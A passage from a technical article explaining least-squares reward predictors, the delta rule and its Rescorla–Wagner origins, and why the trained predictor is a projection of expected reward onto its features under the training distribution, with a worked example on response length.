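# Least-squares reward predictors as projections onto their features under the training distribution

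## What a least-squares reward predictor is

A reward predictor is a function that takes a description of something, such as an advertisement on a web page or a chatbot's answer to a question, and estimates the reward it will earn. The reward may be a click, a human rating or a pellet of food. A least-squares reward predictor estimates reward by adding up weighted features of the input, and training looks for weights that keep the average squared error small. The method dates from 1960, takes little compute to run and is still used in systems that train language models. When no weighting of the features reproduces the true average reward, the predictor can only approximate it, however much data it is trained on, and the approximation depends on which inputs were common in training.

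### Rewards, features and weights

Each input x is followed by a reward R. The same input can earn different rewards, for example because one rater is stricter than another or a user is in a hurry. The *expected reward*, r(x), is the average of R for input x.

The noise can be large. HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, contains chatbot answers that human annotators scored from 0 to 4. *Poolwise* (2026) gives the reliability of a single annotator, measured against the others, as 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging removes this noise, but not any bias the annotators share. In the same dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that the second of two answers got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators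 may favour what they read last. If they do, that bias is part of r(x), because expected reward is the average of the signal, whether or not the signal is a good measure of quality.

The predictor has no access to the input except through its *features*, a list of numbers φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x)). For a chatbot's answer these might be the length, the number of links, or several thousand activations inside a neural network. One feature is usually the constant 1, so that the prediction can differ from zero when every other feature is zero. Each feature has a *weight*, and the prediction is the weighted sum

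f(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

The prediction depends on the input only through its features, so two inputs with identical features get identical predictions, however much their rewards differ. The predictor is linear in its weights, but a feature can be any function of the input, including the square of the input's length.

The *feature span* is the set of functions that some choice of weights can produce. If the expected reward r(x) is in the span, the problem is *realisable*, and some set of weights predicts r(x) exactly for every input. Otherwise the problem is *misspecified*, and every set of weights gives the wrong value for at least one input.

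When no weights w predict the reward exactly, least squares picks the weights with the smallest mean squared error. This is the average of (R − w·φ(x))² over the *training distribution* P, where P(x) is how often input x occurs in training. An input that makes up 45% of the training data therefore counts four and a half times as much as one that makes up 10%. Squaring also gives larger errors more weight, so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1.

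The *delta rule*, also known as LMS for "least mean squares", reduces this error one example at a time:

w ← w + α (R − w·φ(x)) φ(x).

Here α is the step size, a small positive number. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and each weight changes in proportion to that error times the weight's feature. If the reward is higher than predicted, weights on positive features increase. If a feature is zero on this input, its weight doesn't change. The rule stores only the weights, not past examples. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe it as an online form of linear regression that succeeds or fails in the same situations as linear regression.

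### Two origins of the delta rule

The rule's engineering history starts at Stanford with Widrow and Hoff (1960). *Adaptive Switching Circuits* described Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), a pattern-classifying machine. An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four array of toggle switches, set another switch to the desired output, and read the error, which was the desired output minus the weighted sum of the inputs, off a meter. The operator then changed all 17 weights, one for each switch in the array and one for a constant, by the same amount, each in whichever direction reduced the error. Widrow and Hoff showed that the mean squared error is a parabolic surface over the weights with a single minimum value, and that this procedure was steepest descent on that surface, using one pattern at a time.

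Widrow and Hoff acknowledged that a single Adaline can realise only some of the possible ways of sorting patterns into two classes. They argued that this restricted class is still useful and, more importantly, that a procedure can find its best member without trying them all. In one experiment they used 100 noisy three-by-three pictures of the letters X, T, C and J. The best setting they found, after slow training on all 100 pictures several times over, still misclassified 12. Some of those pictures may have been too damaged for any classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 errors were due to linearity. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) gives a clearer example of the limitation. With two on/off inputs, one Adaline can realise 14 of the 16 possible logic functions, but no setting of its weights makes it output "yes" exactly when the two inputs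 agree. The learning rule was still used in high-speed modems and in echo cancellers for long-distance telephone lines.

Psychologists reached the same formula from experiments on animals. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin studied an effect called blocking. An animal first learns that a light signals food, for example. The experimenter then presents the light together with a tone, again followed by food, and the animal learns very little about the tone. Kamin proposed that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a mathematical model. They presented it at a conference in May 1969, according to *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996), and published it in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972).

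In the compact form that Navarro gives in *RW1972*, the animal's expectation is the sum of the associative strengths of all the stimuli present, and each of those strengths changes in proportion to the outcome minus that sum. Blocking follows because, if the light already fully predicts the food, the error is zero and the tone gains no associative strength. If each feature is 1 when its stimulus is present and 0 when it is absent, this is the delta rule, except that the step size may differ between stimuli. Siegel and Allan credit Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with pointing out the equivalence in 1981.

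### Where such predictors occur

The simplest modern example is the linear bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions (called arms) and observes only the chosen arm's reward. *Robust Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) gives the example of online advertising, where the arms are advertisements and the context is a set of facts about the user. There are too many contexts to average the reward in each one separately, so the agent assumes that mean reward is a weighted sum of features and estimates the weights, typically by least squares.

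Researchers have long known that the assumption can fail. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) starts from the realisable model, a weighted sum plus zero-mean noise, and adds a deviation from it. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) still treats the linear model as the base case and misspecification as an extra term of bounded size. According to *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), LinUCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to a least-squares estimate, does not work well under misspecification without modification. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) defines the least-squares estimate relative to a sampling distribution over the arms, which we call P here.

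The second case comes from language-model training. A *reward model* is a learned predictor of reward or preference that developers use to train an AI system or select among its outputs. Most reward models are large neural networks, but the last step is usually linear. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, its final hidden state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant (*reward-lens*, 2026). If developers freeze the rest of the network and fit only the last layer, the hidden state is a fixed feature list φ(x) in the sense above.

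Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did just this with a model called ArmoRM. They ran their data through a frozen network based on Llama-3 8B, saved the features, and fitted 19 kinds of rating, from helpfulness to verbosity, with an off-the-shelf linear-regression solver on an ordinary processor. This stage of ArmoRM is a least-squares reward predictor with no qualification needed. (A later stage, which blends the 19 predictions into one score, trains on comparisons.)

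Other recent systems also use frozen features, though not always squared error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and updates only the reward head, partly to save computation. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a model to hallucinate less, using rewards from probes, which are small predictors that read a network's internal activations. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a probe scores tasks that another model generates. The probe reads a frozen reference model rather than the model in training, so the reward depends only on the task, and the model in training cannot raise its score by shifting the activations the probe reads.

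A third group of predictors fits numerical ratings by squared error but trains the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one such model on helpfulness scores alone, and it scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. Models they trained from scratch on comparisons between answers scored 91.5% to 92.7%. Their best result, 94.1%, came from training the ratings model further on comparisons. Regression on ratings is therefore competitive with the more common method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as training the same kind of linear head on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *MedGUIDE* (2025) uses squared error to fit five scores for each answer in a clinical benchmark, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to predict rewards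 for samples that lack a human-written critique.

### Reward now and value later

Predicting reward is narrower than predicting value. The *value* of a situation is the expected total of its immediate and later rewards, usually with later ones discounted. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may receive no reward for that turn and a high rating for the next, so the question can have low reward but high value.

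Predicting immediate reward is simpler than predicting value, because the target R does not depend on the predictor's weights. Temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn values, replaces R in the delta rule with R + γf(x′), where x′ is the next input and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This target includes the predictor's own estimate, so it changes whenever the weights change, and the limit is in general no longer the ordinary least-squares fit. The two rules are the same when γ = 0.

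### The three-response example

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a short, medium or long response. The short one leaves out what the user needed, the long one makes it hard to find, and the medium one states it clearly. The predictor's only features are a constant and the response's length.

| Response | Constant | Length | Expected reward r | Share of training P |
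|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Long | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The numbers are invented, but length is a realistic feature. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their rating objectives correlated highly with verbosity.

The predictor puts weight w₀ on the constant and w₁ on length. Its predictions for the short, medium and long responses are w₀, w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + 2w₁, which lie on a straight line. Predicting the first two correctly requires w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1. The prediction for the long response is then 2, but its expected reward is 0.

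Every straight line is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the three responses. A line's prediction for medium is halfway between its predictions for short and long, so short plus long minus twice medium is always 0. For the expected rewards, the same sum is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. The three errors must make up this difference of 2, with the medium error counting double, so they can't all be smaller than 0.5. The flat line at 0.5 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 0.5 on each response. The problem is misspecified because the current features can't represent the expected rewards. Adding length squared as a feature fixes this, since 2 × length − length² gives 0, 1, 0.

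Two steps of the delta rule show how learning from one response changes the prediction for another. Both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The first response is medium and has a reward of 1. The error is 1 and both features are 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. The prediction for long responses is now 0.3, before any have appeared. The second response is long and has a reward of 0. The error is −0.3, so w₀ falls by 0.03 and w₁, whose feature is 2, falls by 0.06. This improves the prediction for long responses, which drops to 0.15. But it also lowers the prediction for medium responses from 0.2 to 0.11, further from the correct value of 1.

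More data cannot resolve this conflict, because no straight line passes through all three averages even when unlimited data has fixed them at exactly 0, 1 and 0. Some lines still fit better than others. Ignoring noise, the line that is exactly right on short and medium responses has a mean squared error of 0.10 × 2² = 0.40 under P, because it is wrong by 2 on the rare long responses. The flat line at 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 on all three lengths, so its mean squared error is 0.25. Neither line is the best available. The next step is to find the line that the delta rule reaches after unlimited training, and to show how it depends on the expected rewards and on the shares 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

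## How the delta rule reaches its fixed point

A single delta-rule update depends on which input came up and on the noise in its reward. Averaging over both shows where the weights are heading. Multiplied out, the update is αRφ(x) − α(w·φ(x))φ(x). If every input is a fresh draw from P, the current weights carry no information about the next input, and the average update is

α(b − Aw), where A = E[φφᵀ] and b = E[φr].

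E[·] stands for the average over P. A is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of φᵢ times φⱼ, and b lists the average of each feature times the expected reward. The noisy reward R no longer appears, because its noise averages to zero for each input separately. Noise can slow learning down, but it can't change the point at which the average update is zero. At that point Aw = b, and if A has an inverse there is exactly one solution, the *fixed point*

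w* = A⁻¹b.

In the three-response example the average length is 0.65 and the average squared length is 0.85. Both entries of b are 0.45, because only medium responses earn a reward and both of their features are 1. The fixed point therefore solves

w₀ + 0.65w₁ = 0.45

0.65w₀ + 0.85w₁ = 0.45,

which gives w* = (0.21, 0.37). The predictions for short, medium and long responses are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.95. So the highest prediction goes to long responses, which earn nothing, even though a tenth of an unlimited supply of training data shows them earning nothing.

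The expected reward minus the prediction is −0.21 for short responses, 0.42 for medium and −0.95 for long. Weighted by the training shares, these errors add up to zero, so the expected change in the constant's weight is zero. The expected change in the weight on length is also zero, because medium responses contribute 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.19 and long ones contribute 0.10 × 2 × (−0.95) = −0.19. The mean squared error is 0.19, against 0.25 for the flat line at 0.5. No other line does better, because b − Aw, which is zero here, is half the downhill slope of the mean squared error, and that error has a single lowest point. Geometrically, the predictions at that point are the projection of r onto the feature span.

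### Step size and speed

Whether the weights get to w* depends on what "get to" means. The weakest sense concerns the mean of the weights over many training runs with different random draws. From one step to the next, the gap between this mean and w* changes by a fixed rule:

new gap = (I − αA) × old gap,

where I is the identity matrix. Along each eigenvector of A, a direction that A stretches without turning, the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, the amount of stretch. The mean converges if all these factors lie between −1 and 1, which requires α to be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The example has eigenvalues 1.58 and 0.27, so the limit is 1.27.

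The smaller eigenvalue determines how long convergence takes. At α = 0.1, the gap to the fixed point shrinks to a little over a third of its size in about 6 steps along the first direction and about 37 along the second. Movement along the first direction raises or lowers all three predictions together, while movement along the second tilts the line. With weights starting at zero, the mean predictions after ten steps are 0.22, 0.47 and 0.71. The overall level is roughly right by then, but the line is still too flat. If training stopped there, the error on long responses would be smaller than at the fixed point, purely because training was short.

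The weights can converge on average while their variance grows without bound, so keeping the variance bounded requires a smaller step. Défossez and Bach (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, show that the largest step that does so is at most 2 divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 1.08 in the example. Their exact condition, which also involves fourth powers of the features, lowers the limit to 0.68.

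The fluctuations can grow because updates overshoot. A long response has features 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5, so one update multiplies the error on that response by 1 − 5α, which is −4 at α = 1. Across many runs, overshoots in opposite directions cancel in the mean, but their squares do not. Yuille (2005) proves the one-weight version in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*. If each update multiplies the weight by a random number a and adds another random number, the mean converges when the average of a is between −1 and 1, but the variance converges only if the average of a² is also below 1. When only the first condition holds, the mean settles while the fluctuations grow without limit.

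### Why the weights keep moving

Below the safe step size the variance is bounded, but it isn't zero. Yuille's first theorem gives both the mean and the covariance at equilibrium for any update that is linear in the weights. Applied to the delta rule, the mean is w*, and the covariance C (the matrix of the weights' variances and covariances) satisfies

C = E[(I − αφφᵀ) C (I − αφφᵀ)] + α² E[(R − w*·φ)² φφᵀ].

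The first term is what remains of earlier fluctuations after one more update. The second is the disturbance added by the current example, and it vanishes only if R − w*·φ is zero for every training example. That difference consists of the noise in the reward and the residual e(x), so even without noise, the weights stop moving only if the problem is realisable.

Suppose the rewards are noiseless and the weights are at w*. The next long response still has an error of −0.95, and at α = 0.1 the update halves the prediction for long responses to 0.47. Medium responses, the only ones that earn a reward, then gradually raise it again. At equilibrium, the prediction for long responses averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.36, all of it due to misspecification. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.11. So at any given step, a predictor trained with a constant step size can be some distance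 from the fixed point, in a direction that depends on the last few examples.

The variance is roughly proportional to the step, as *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) also finds for stochastic gradient descent on squared error. It is only roughly proportional because the randomness of the inputs adds a correction that itself depends on the step, as *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) notes for fixed-step linear learning in general. Standard deviations can also understate the swings. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) finds that the delta rule with weight decay produces heavy-tailed equilibrium weights unless the range of the inputs is restricted and the step is small enough. With heavy tails, very large deviations are much more common than under a bell curve. Lengths of 0, 1 and 2 have a restricted range, but raw word counts with no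 upper limit might not.

### Shrinking steps and averaged weights

There are two standard ways to make a single run converge to w* itself. The older one is to shrink the step size over time. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, studied how to find the input at which a function equals a given value when each trial gives only a noisy observation of the function. Their sequence of trials converges in probability to that input. For the delta rule, the function is the average update and the given value is zero.

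The classical conditions are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first lets the weights move any distance from a bad start, and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second.

Shrinking steps can make convergence very slow, though. With the sequence 1/k, the mean gap along the example's slow direction takes about 2,000 updates to fall to a tenth of its starting size, compared with about 84 for a constant step of 0.1.

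The other way to reach w* is to keep the step size constant and average the weights over the whole run. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, prove that this average converges to w* without assuming that the linear model is correct. The weights form a random process whose stable long-run distribution has mean w*, and the running average converges to that mean. After n updates, the error in excess of w*'s own error falls in proportion to 1/n.

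Défossez and Bach split this excess into a part due to the starting weights, which shrinks as 1/(α²n²), and a part due to noise and residuals, which shrinks as 1/n. In the noiseless example at α = 0.1, the latest weights have an average excess of 0.037 at equilibrium, while the average of 1,000 successive weight vectors has an excess of about 0.0007. Neither method reduces the error of 0.19 that remains at w*.

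Averaging works this well only because the update is linear in the weights. Bach and Moulines point out that for other losses, such as the logistic loss used in classification, the long-run mean of the weights under a constant step size is generally not the best predictor.

### Undetermined weights and inputs that come in runs

So far A has had an inverse, but it has none when some combination of features is zero on every training input. The data then leave part of the weights undetermined. If training contains only medium responses, both features are always 1, so every update changes both weights by the same amount and their difference keeps its initial value. The data determine only the sum, w₀ + w₁ = 1. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 1.5 for a long response. Weights that start at (1, 0) stay there and predict 1. The two predictors agree on all the training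 data, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Bach and Moulines set this case aside by considering only the directions in which the inputs vary.

The other assumption was that each input is drawn independently. Real data often come in runs, as when one user sends several similar questions in a row. (If the predictor influences which inputs come next, P can change as well.) Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, study inputs that follow a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before. With a constant step, the mean of the weights then settles at a distance from w* roughly proportional to the step, so averaging the weights doesn't remove this error.

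If each response in the example repeats the previous one's length with probability one half, and is otherwise a fresh draw, the overall shares are still 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. But at α = 0.1, the mean predictions become 0.17, 0.62 and 1.07. After the first long response in a run, the weights have already shifted to fit long responses, so the repeats produce smaller errors and smaller corrections. This happens at every length, but the effect is strongest for long responses because they have the largest features. They therefore pull the line down less than they would if they arrived separately.

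A smaller step size reduces the bias. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which Huo and colleagues recommend, also reduces it. The method is to train with two step sizes, one double the other, and take twice the average from the smaller minus the average from the larger. Step sizes of 0.05 and 0.1 give mean predictions of 1.016 and 1.067 for long responses, and combining them gives 0.965, much closer to the fixed point's 0.947.

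The same researchers tested the method in *Effectiveness of Constant Stepsize in Markovian LSA and Statistical Inference* (Huo, Chen and Xie, 2023). In one simulation with a million observations, nominal 95% confidence intervals from a constant step of 0.2 never contained the target, while 95.2% of those computed with extrapolation did. They also note that the bias is zero in linear regression when the model is correct and the noise is independent, even if the inputs are correlated. This fits the example, where runs change how much each input counts. That change makes no difference if one line fits every input exactly.

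### Equilibria of the Rescorla–Wagner model

Psychologists also asked what associative strengths the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts for animals and people after long training, and Danks (2003) worked out the answer in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. Griffiths, Danks and Tenenbaum, in *Dynamic Causal Learning*, relate it to conditional ΔP, an existing theory of causal judgement. A cue's conditional contrast is the probability of the outcome with the cue present minus the probability with it absent, with the other cues held fixed. The theory makes a prediction only when this contrast is the same whatever the other cues are, and the Rescorla–Wagner model converges to the contrast in exactly those situations.

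The delta rule also has a fixed point in situations where conditional ΔP makes no prediction. Yuille considers two causes that each produce an effect independently. If each succeeds half the time, the effect follows 50% of the time with one cause present, 75% with both and never with neither. The contrast for either cause is then 0.5 when the other is absent and 0.25 when it is present, so there is no single value for conditional ΔP to use. If the four combinations are equally common and there is no constant cue, the delta rule gives each cause a strength of 0.42.

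Yuille also analyses a variant that updates a cause's strength only when that cause appears alone. It recovers the true 0.5 because trials with both causes no longer affect the estimate. In this example, the estimate's equilibrium variance is 0.25α/(2 − α), which gives a standard deviation of 0.11 at α = 0.1. But if one cause is always present, the other's strength stays at its initial value.

Researchers now use these equilibria routinely. Ghirlanda's *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* (2018) shows how to calculate associative strengths for several models without simulating learning. The R package NDL implements Danks's equations.

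### Which changes to the rule move the fixed point

Rescorla and Wagner allowed each cue its own learning rate, to reflect how noticeable it is. These rates don't change w*. If feature i has rate αᵢ, its average update is αᵢ times entry i of b − Aw, which is zero at the same weights for any positive rates. The rates affect only the path that training takes, unless A has no inverse, in which case they can also affect where it ends. In the medium-only case, doubling the constant's rate makes training from zero end at (0.67, 0.33) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

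Other common modifications do move the fixed point, as the example shows:

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, with or without separate rates per feature | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Doubled rate on rewarded trials | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.20 |

*Weight decay* subtracts a small multiple of the weights, αcw, at every step. The average update becomes α(b − Aw − cw), and the fixed point becomes (A + cI)⁻¹b, the ridge regression solution. Along each eigenvector of A, decay multiplies the component of w* by λ/(λ + c). With c = 0.1, this factor is 0.94 for the fast direction and 0.73 for the slow one, so decay mostly flattens the line. This lowers the prediction for long responses here, and would do so whether or not they were bad. With only a constant feature and a reward that is always 1, the predictor would settle at 0.91 with decay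 and at the correct value of 1 without it. Decay also makes the fixed point independent of the starting weights, because A + cI always has an inverse.

The second modification, slower learning on trials without reward than on trials with it, is part of the original psychological model. Rescorla and Wagner had to assume it, as Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu (2021) note in *Elaboration of a model of Pavlovian learning and performance*. Suppose one cue is always present and brings a reward of 1 with probability p. If the learning rate is twice as high on rewarded trials, the average increases and decreases in the prediction V balance when 2p(1 − V) = (1 − p)V, which gives V = 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.5 the prediction settles at 0.67, as if each rewarded trial had occurred twice. In the three-response example, only medium responses are rewarded, so they count double. This steepens the line and raises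 the prediction for long responses to 1.20, above any reward a response can earn.

Many models of human learning instead use one rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* describes higher rates for positive errors as a common finding. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a single constant cue, the error is positive exactly when there is a reward, so the limit is the same 2p/(1 + p). With other rewards, noise also affects the limit. The prediction for an input that always earns 0.5 settles at 0.5, while the prediction for one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability settles at 0.67, though both inputs have the same expected reward.

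Distorted predictions can still help in choosing between actions. According to *Three heads are better than two*, Cazé and van der Meer proved that unequal rates can separate the values of actions better than equal ones in the long run. With the doubled rate, options that pay off 10% and 20% of the time get predictions of 0.18 and 0.33, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.15. For options that pay off 80% and 90% of the time, the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.06.

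## Why the fixed point is a projection of the expected reward

Projection is a geometric idea, so it needs lengths and angles for functions, and the training distribution provides them. The *inner product* of two functions f and g is their average product over P:

E_P[fg] = Σ P(x) f(x) g(x).

A function's squared length is its inner product with itself. The squared distance between a predictor f and the expected reward r is therefore E_P[(r − f)²], the mean squared error without noise. Two functions are *orthogonal*, the equivalent of perpendicular, if their inner product is zero.

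Write p(x) = w*·φ(x) for the prediction at the fixed point and e(x) = r(x) − p(x) for the residual. The fixed-point equation was Aw* = b, and its row i is E_P[φᵢp] = E_P[φᵢr]. Subtracting one side from the other gives

E_P[φᵢe] = 0 for every feature i.

So the residual is orthogonal to every feature. It is also orthogonal to every function in the feature span, including p itself, because its inner product with any such function is a weighted sum of zeros.

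In the three-response example, orthogonality to the constant and to length forces P(x)e(x) to be proportional to −1, 2, −1 for the short, medium and long responses, which determines the residual up to a scale factor. The actual values are −0.095, 0.189 and −0.095, and dividing them by the training shares gives the errors found earlier, −0.21, 0.42 and −0.95. The residual is 4.5 times as large for long responses as for short ones because short responses are 4.5 times as common in training.

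Now take any other function g in the span. Its error is r − g = e + (p − g). Since p − g is also in the span, it is orthogonal to e, and the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

E_P[(r − g)²] = E_P[e²] + E_P[(p − g)²].

This is Pythagoras's theorem. The last term can't be negative, so no g is closer to r than p is, and g is equally close only if it equals p on every input that occurs in training. For the flat line at 0.5, the equation is 0.25 = 0.1895 + 0.0605.

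The identity also shows that any member of the span with nearly the minimum error makes nearly the same predictions as p. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) uses this to study chains of predictors, each fitted to its own features plus the previous predictor's output. The mean squared change in the predictions from one predictor to the next equals the fall in mean squared error, so the predictions change little when the error falls little. The same paper shows that approximate orthogonality implies approximate optimality. If the average product of f's error with f itself is at most δ in absolute value, and with each alternative g at most ε, then f's mean squared error exceeds that of the best alternative by at most 2δ + 2ε.

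### The projection as a matrix

Schoknecht, in *Optimality of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Linear Function Approximation*, writes the projection as a single matrix. Let Φ have one row of features per input, and let D be a diagonal matrix of the shares P(x). Then p = Πr, where

Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD.

Applying Π a second time changes nothing, because p is already in the span. In the example, each row of Π shows how much the three expected rewards contribute to one prediction:

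| Prediction for | r(short) | r(medium) | r(long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.89 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Long | −0.47 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Only medium responses have a non-zero expected reward, so the middle column contains the predictions found earlier. The prediction for long responses is so high because it depends more on the reward for medium responses than on the reward for long ones, as the last row shows. If long responses were harmful and earned −1 instead of 0, the three predictions would be 0.32, 0.37 and 0.42, with long responses still the highest.

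### Projection, residual and noise

An observed reward R also contains noise, ε = R − r(x). Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split each observation into three parts:

R = p(x) + e(x) + ε.

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) call e the nonlinearity in *Assumption Lean Regression*. They stress that the orthogonality of e and ε to the features follows from how they are defined and requires no assumption about the true reward.

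Noise is uncorrelated with every function of the input, so no predictor could predict it, but the residual is uncorrelated only with functions in the span of the features. In the example, the residual's average product with length squared is −0.19, so adding length squared as a feature could reduce the residual.

Because the noise and residual are orthogonal, their mean squares add. Suppose each rating is too high or too low by 0.5 with equal probability, so the noise has a variance of 0.25. The predictor's mean squared error on observed rewards is then 0.1895 + 0.25, or about 0.44. The total alone isn't enough to determine how much of the error comes from misspecification. If several raters score the same responses independently, their disagreement provides an estimate of the noise variance, and the rest of the mean squared error is due to the residual. The average signed training error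 can't separate the two, because least squares with a constant feature always makes it zero.

More data averages out the noise's effect on the weights but does not reduce the residual. With n independent examples, least squares solves the fixed-point equation with sample averages in place of averages over P. As n grows, the sample averages converge to the true ones and the weights converge to w*. In the example with noise, the error exceeds that of w* by roughly 1.1/n, which is about 0.001 for a thousand examples. The residual's contribution stays at 0.1895 until someone changes the features or the training distribution. The noise itself does not shrink either, and Berk and colleagues mention that it is sometimes called "irreducible variation" because it remains even when the true response is known.

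The residual also makes small samples less reliable. Buja and colleagues show that fitted weights vary from sample to sample even without noise if the model is misspecified and the inputs are random. In samples of 100 noiseless responses, the prediction for long responses varies with a standard deviation of about 0.17 because some samples contain more long responses than others. With 10,000 responses, the standard deviation falls to about 0.02.

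The textbook formula for standard errors gives only 0.10 for samples of 100. It assumes errors of the same typical size at every input, but here the largest errors fall on long responses, which also have the most influence on the slope. The "sandwich" estimator instead uses each example's squared error. Buja and colleagues credit White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) with showing that this estimator remains valid in large samples when the true function isn't linear. In their own regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors were between 0.58 and 1.84 times the textbook ones, so the textbook formula can err in either direction.

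### What the projection preserves

Orthogonality to a feature means that the predictions and the expected rewards have the same average over P when both are multiplied by that feature. If one of the features is constant, the average prediction equals the average reward, which is 0.45 in the example.

An *indicator feature* is 1 for inputs in some group and 0 for all others. If it is in the span, the average prediction within the group is also right. Researchers in algorithmic fairness call this kind of property *multiaccuracy*, and *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* points out that ordinary least squares already has it for every function in the span.

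A predictor can get a group's average reward right and still make large errors within the group. Suppose the predictor in the example had a constant and an indicator for "not short" instead of length. It would correctly predict 0 for short responses, and it would predict 0.82 for both medium and long ones. That is the correct average for medium and long responses together, since 82% of them are medium, but it is far too high for the long ones.

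*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a set of lecture slides, shows the same effect in a random walk over 1,000 positions. Each episode starts in the middle and ends off the left edge with a reward of −1 or off the right edge with a reward of +1. The predictor has one indicator for each block of 100 positions. It estimates the final reward from complete episodes, so the target doesn't depend on the predictor's weights and the projection result applies. In the leftmost block, the walk visits the position nearest the centre more than three times as often as the one at the left edge, so the block's estimate is higher than the plain average of its true values.

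A least-squares predictor can even rank inputs within a group backwards. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) gives an example with two yes/no features, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The first is present in a third of inputs, and the second in half, independently of the first. Least squares gives the first feature no weight and predicts 1/3 when the second is absent and 2/3 when it is present. Among inputs that have the first feature, the average prediction and the average outcome are both 1/2. But within that group the outcome is 1 when the second feature is absent and 0 when it is present, so the predictor ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Logistic regression produces the same predictions.

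Adjusting the predictor after fitting can also make its averages wrong. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, clipping predictions to that range reduces their squared error, but *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) notes that it may break multiaccuracy. The lower error is consistent with the Pythagorean theorem because the clipped predictor is usually outside the span. The paper proposes running least squares on the remaining errors, clipping again, and repeating until the predictions are both multiaccurate and between 0 and 1.

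If there are as many independent features as inputs, the span contains every function of the input and Π is the identity matrix. The projection then equals r on every input that occurs in training. One indicator per input is such a set of features, and so are the constant, length and length squared in the example.

The predictions depend on the features only through their span, and many different feature lists have the same span. Suppose the example's features were length and brevity, defined as 2 minus length. Their sum is always 2, so the span still contains the constant, and the predictions are still 0.21, 0.58 and 0.95. The weights become 0.47 for length and 0.11 for brevity. Because both are positive, someone reading them as preferences might conclude that the predictor favours both short and long answers, even though its predictions increase with length.

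When features are redundant on every possible input, the weights are undetermined, as in the medium-only case, but the predictions are still determined. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) gives the example of including a person's weight in both pounds and kilograms.

However, the choice of features within a span affects training. Measuring length from its average of 0.65 raises the smaller eigenvalue of A from 0.27 to 0.43, so at α = 0.1 the slow part of the gap to the fixed point shrinks to about a third of its size in 23 steps instead of 37. The choice also changes the effect of weight decay, because decay penalises the weights themselves.

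### Explained variance and correlation

With a constant feature, p and r have the same average and the residual averages zero. Pythagoras then splits the variance of the expected reward:

Var(r) = Var(p) + E_P[e²].

In the example, 0.2475 = 0.058 + 0.1895. The proportion explained, R² = Var(p)/Var(r), is 0.23.

R² also determines the correlation between prediction and expected reward. Since r = p + e and e is uncorrelated with p, the covariance of p and r is just Var(p). Dividing by both standard deviations gives

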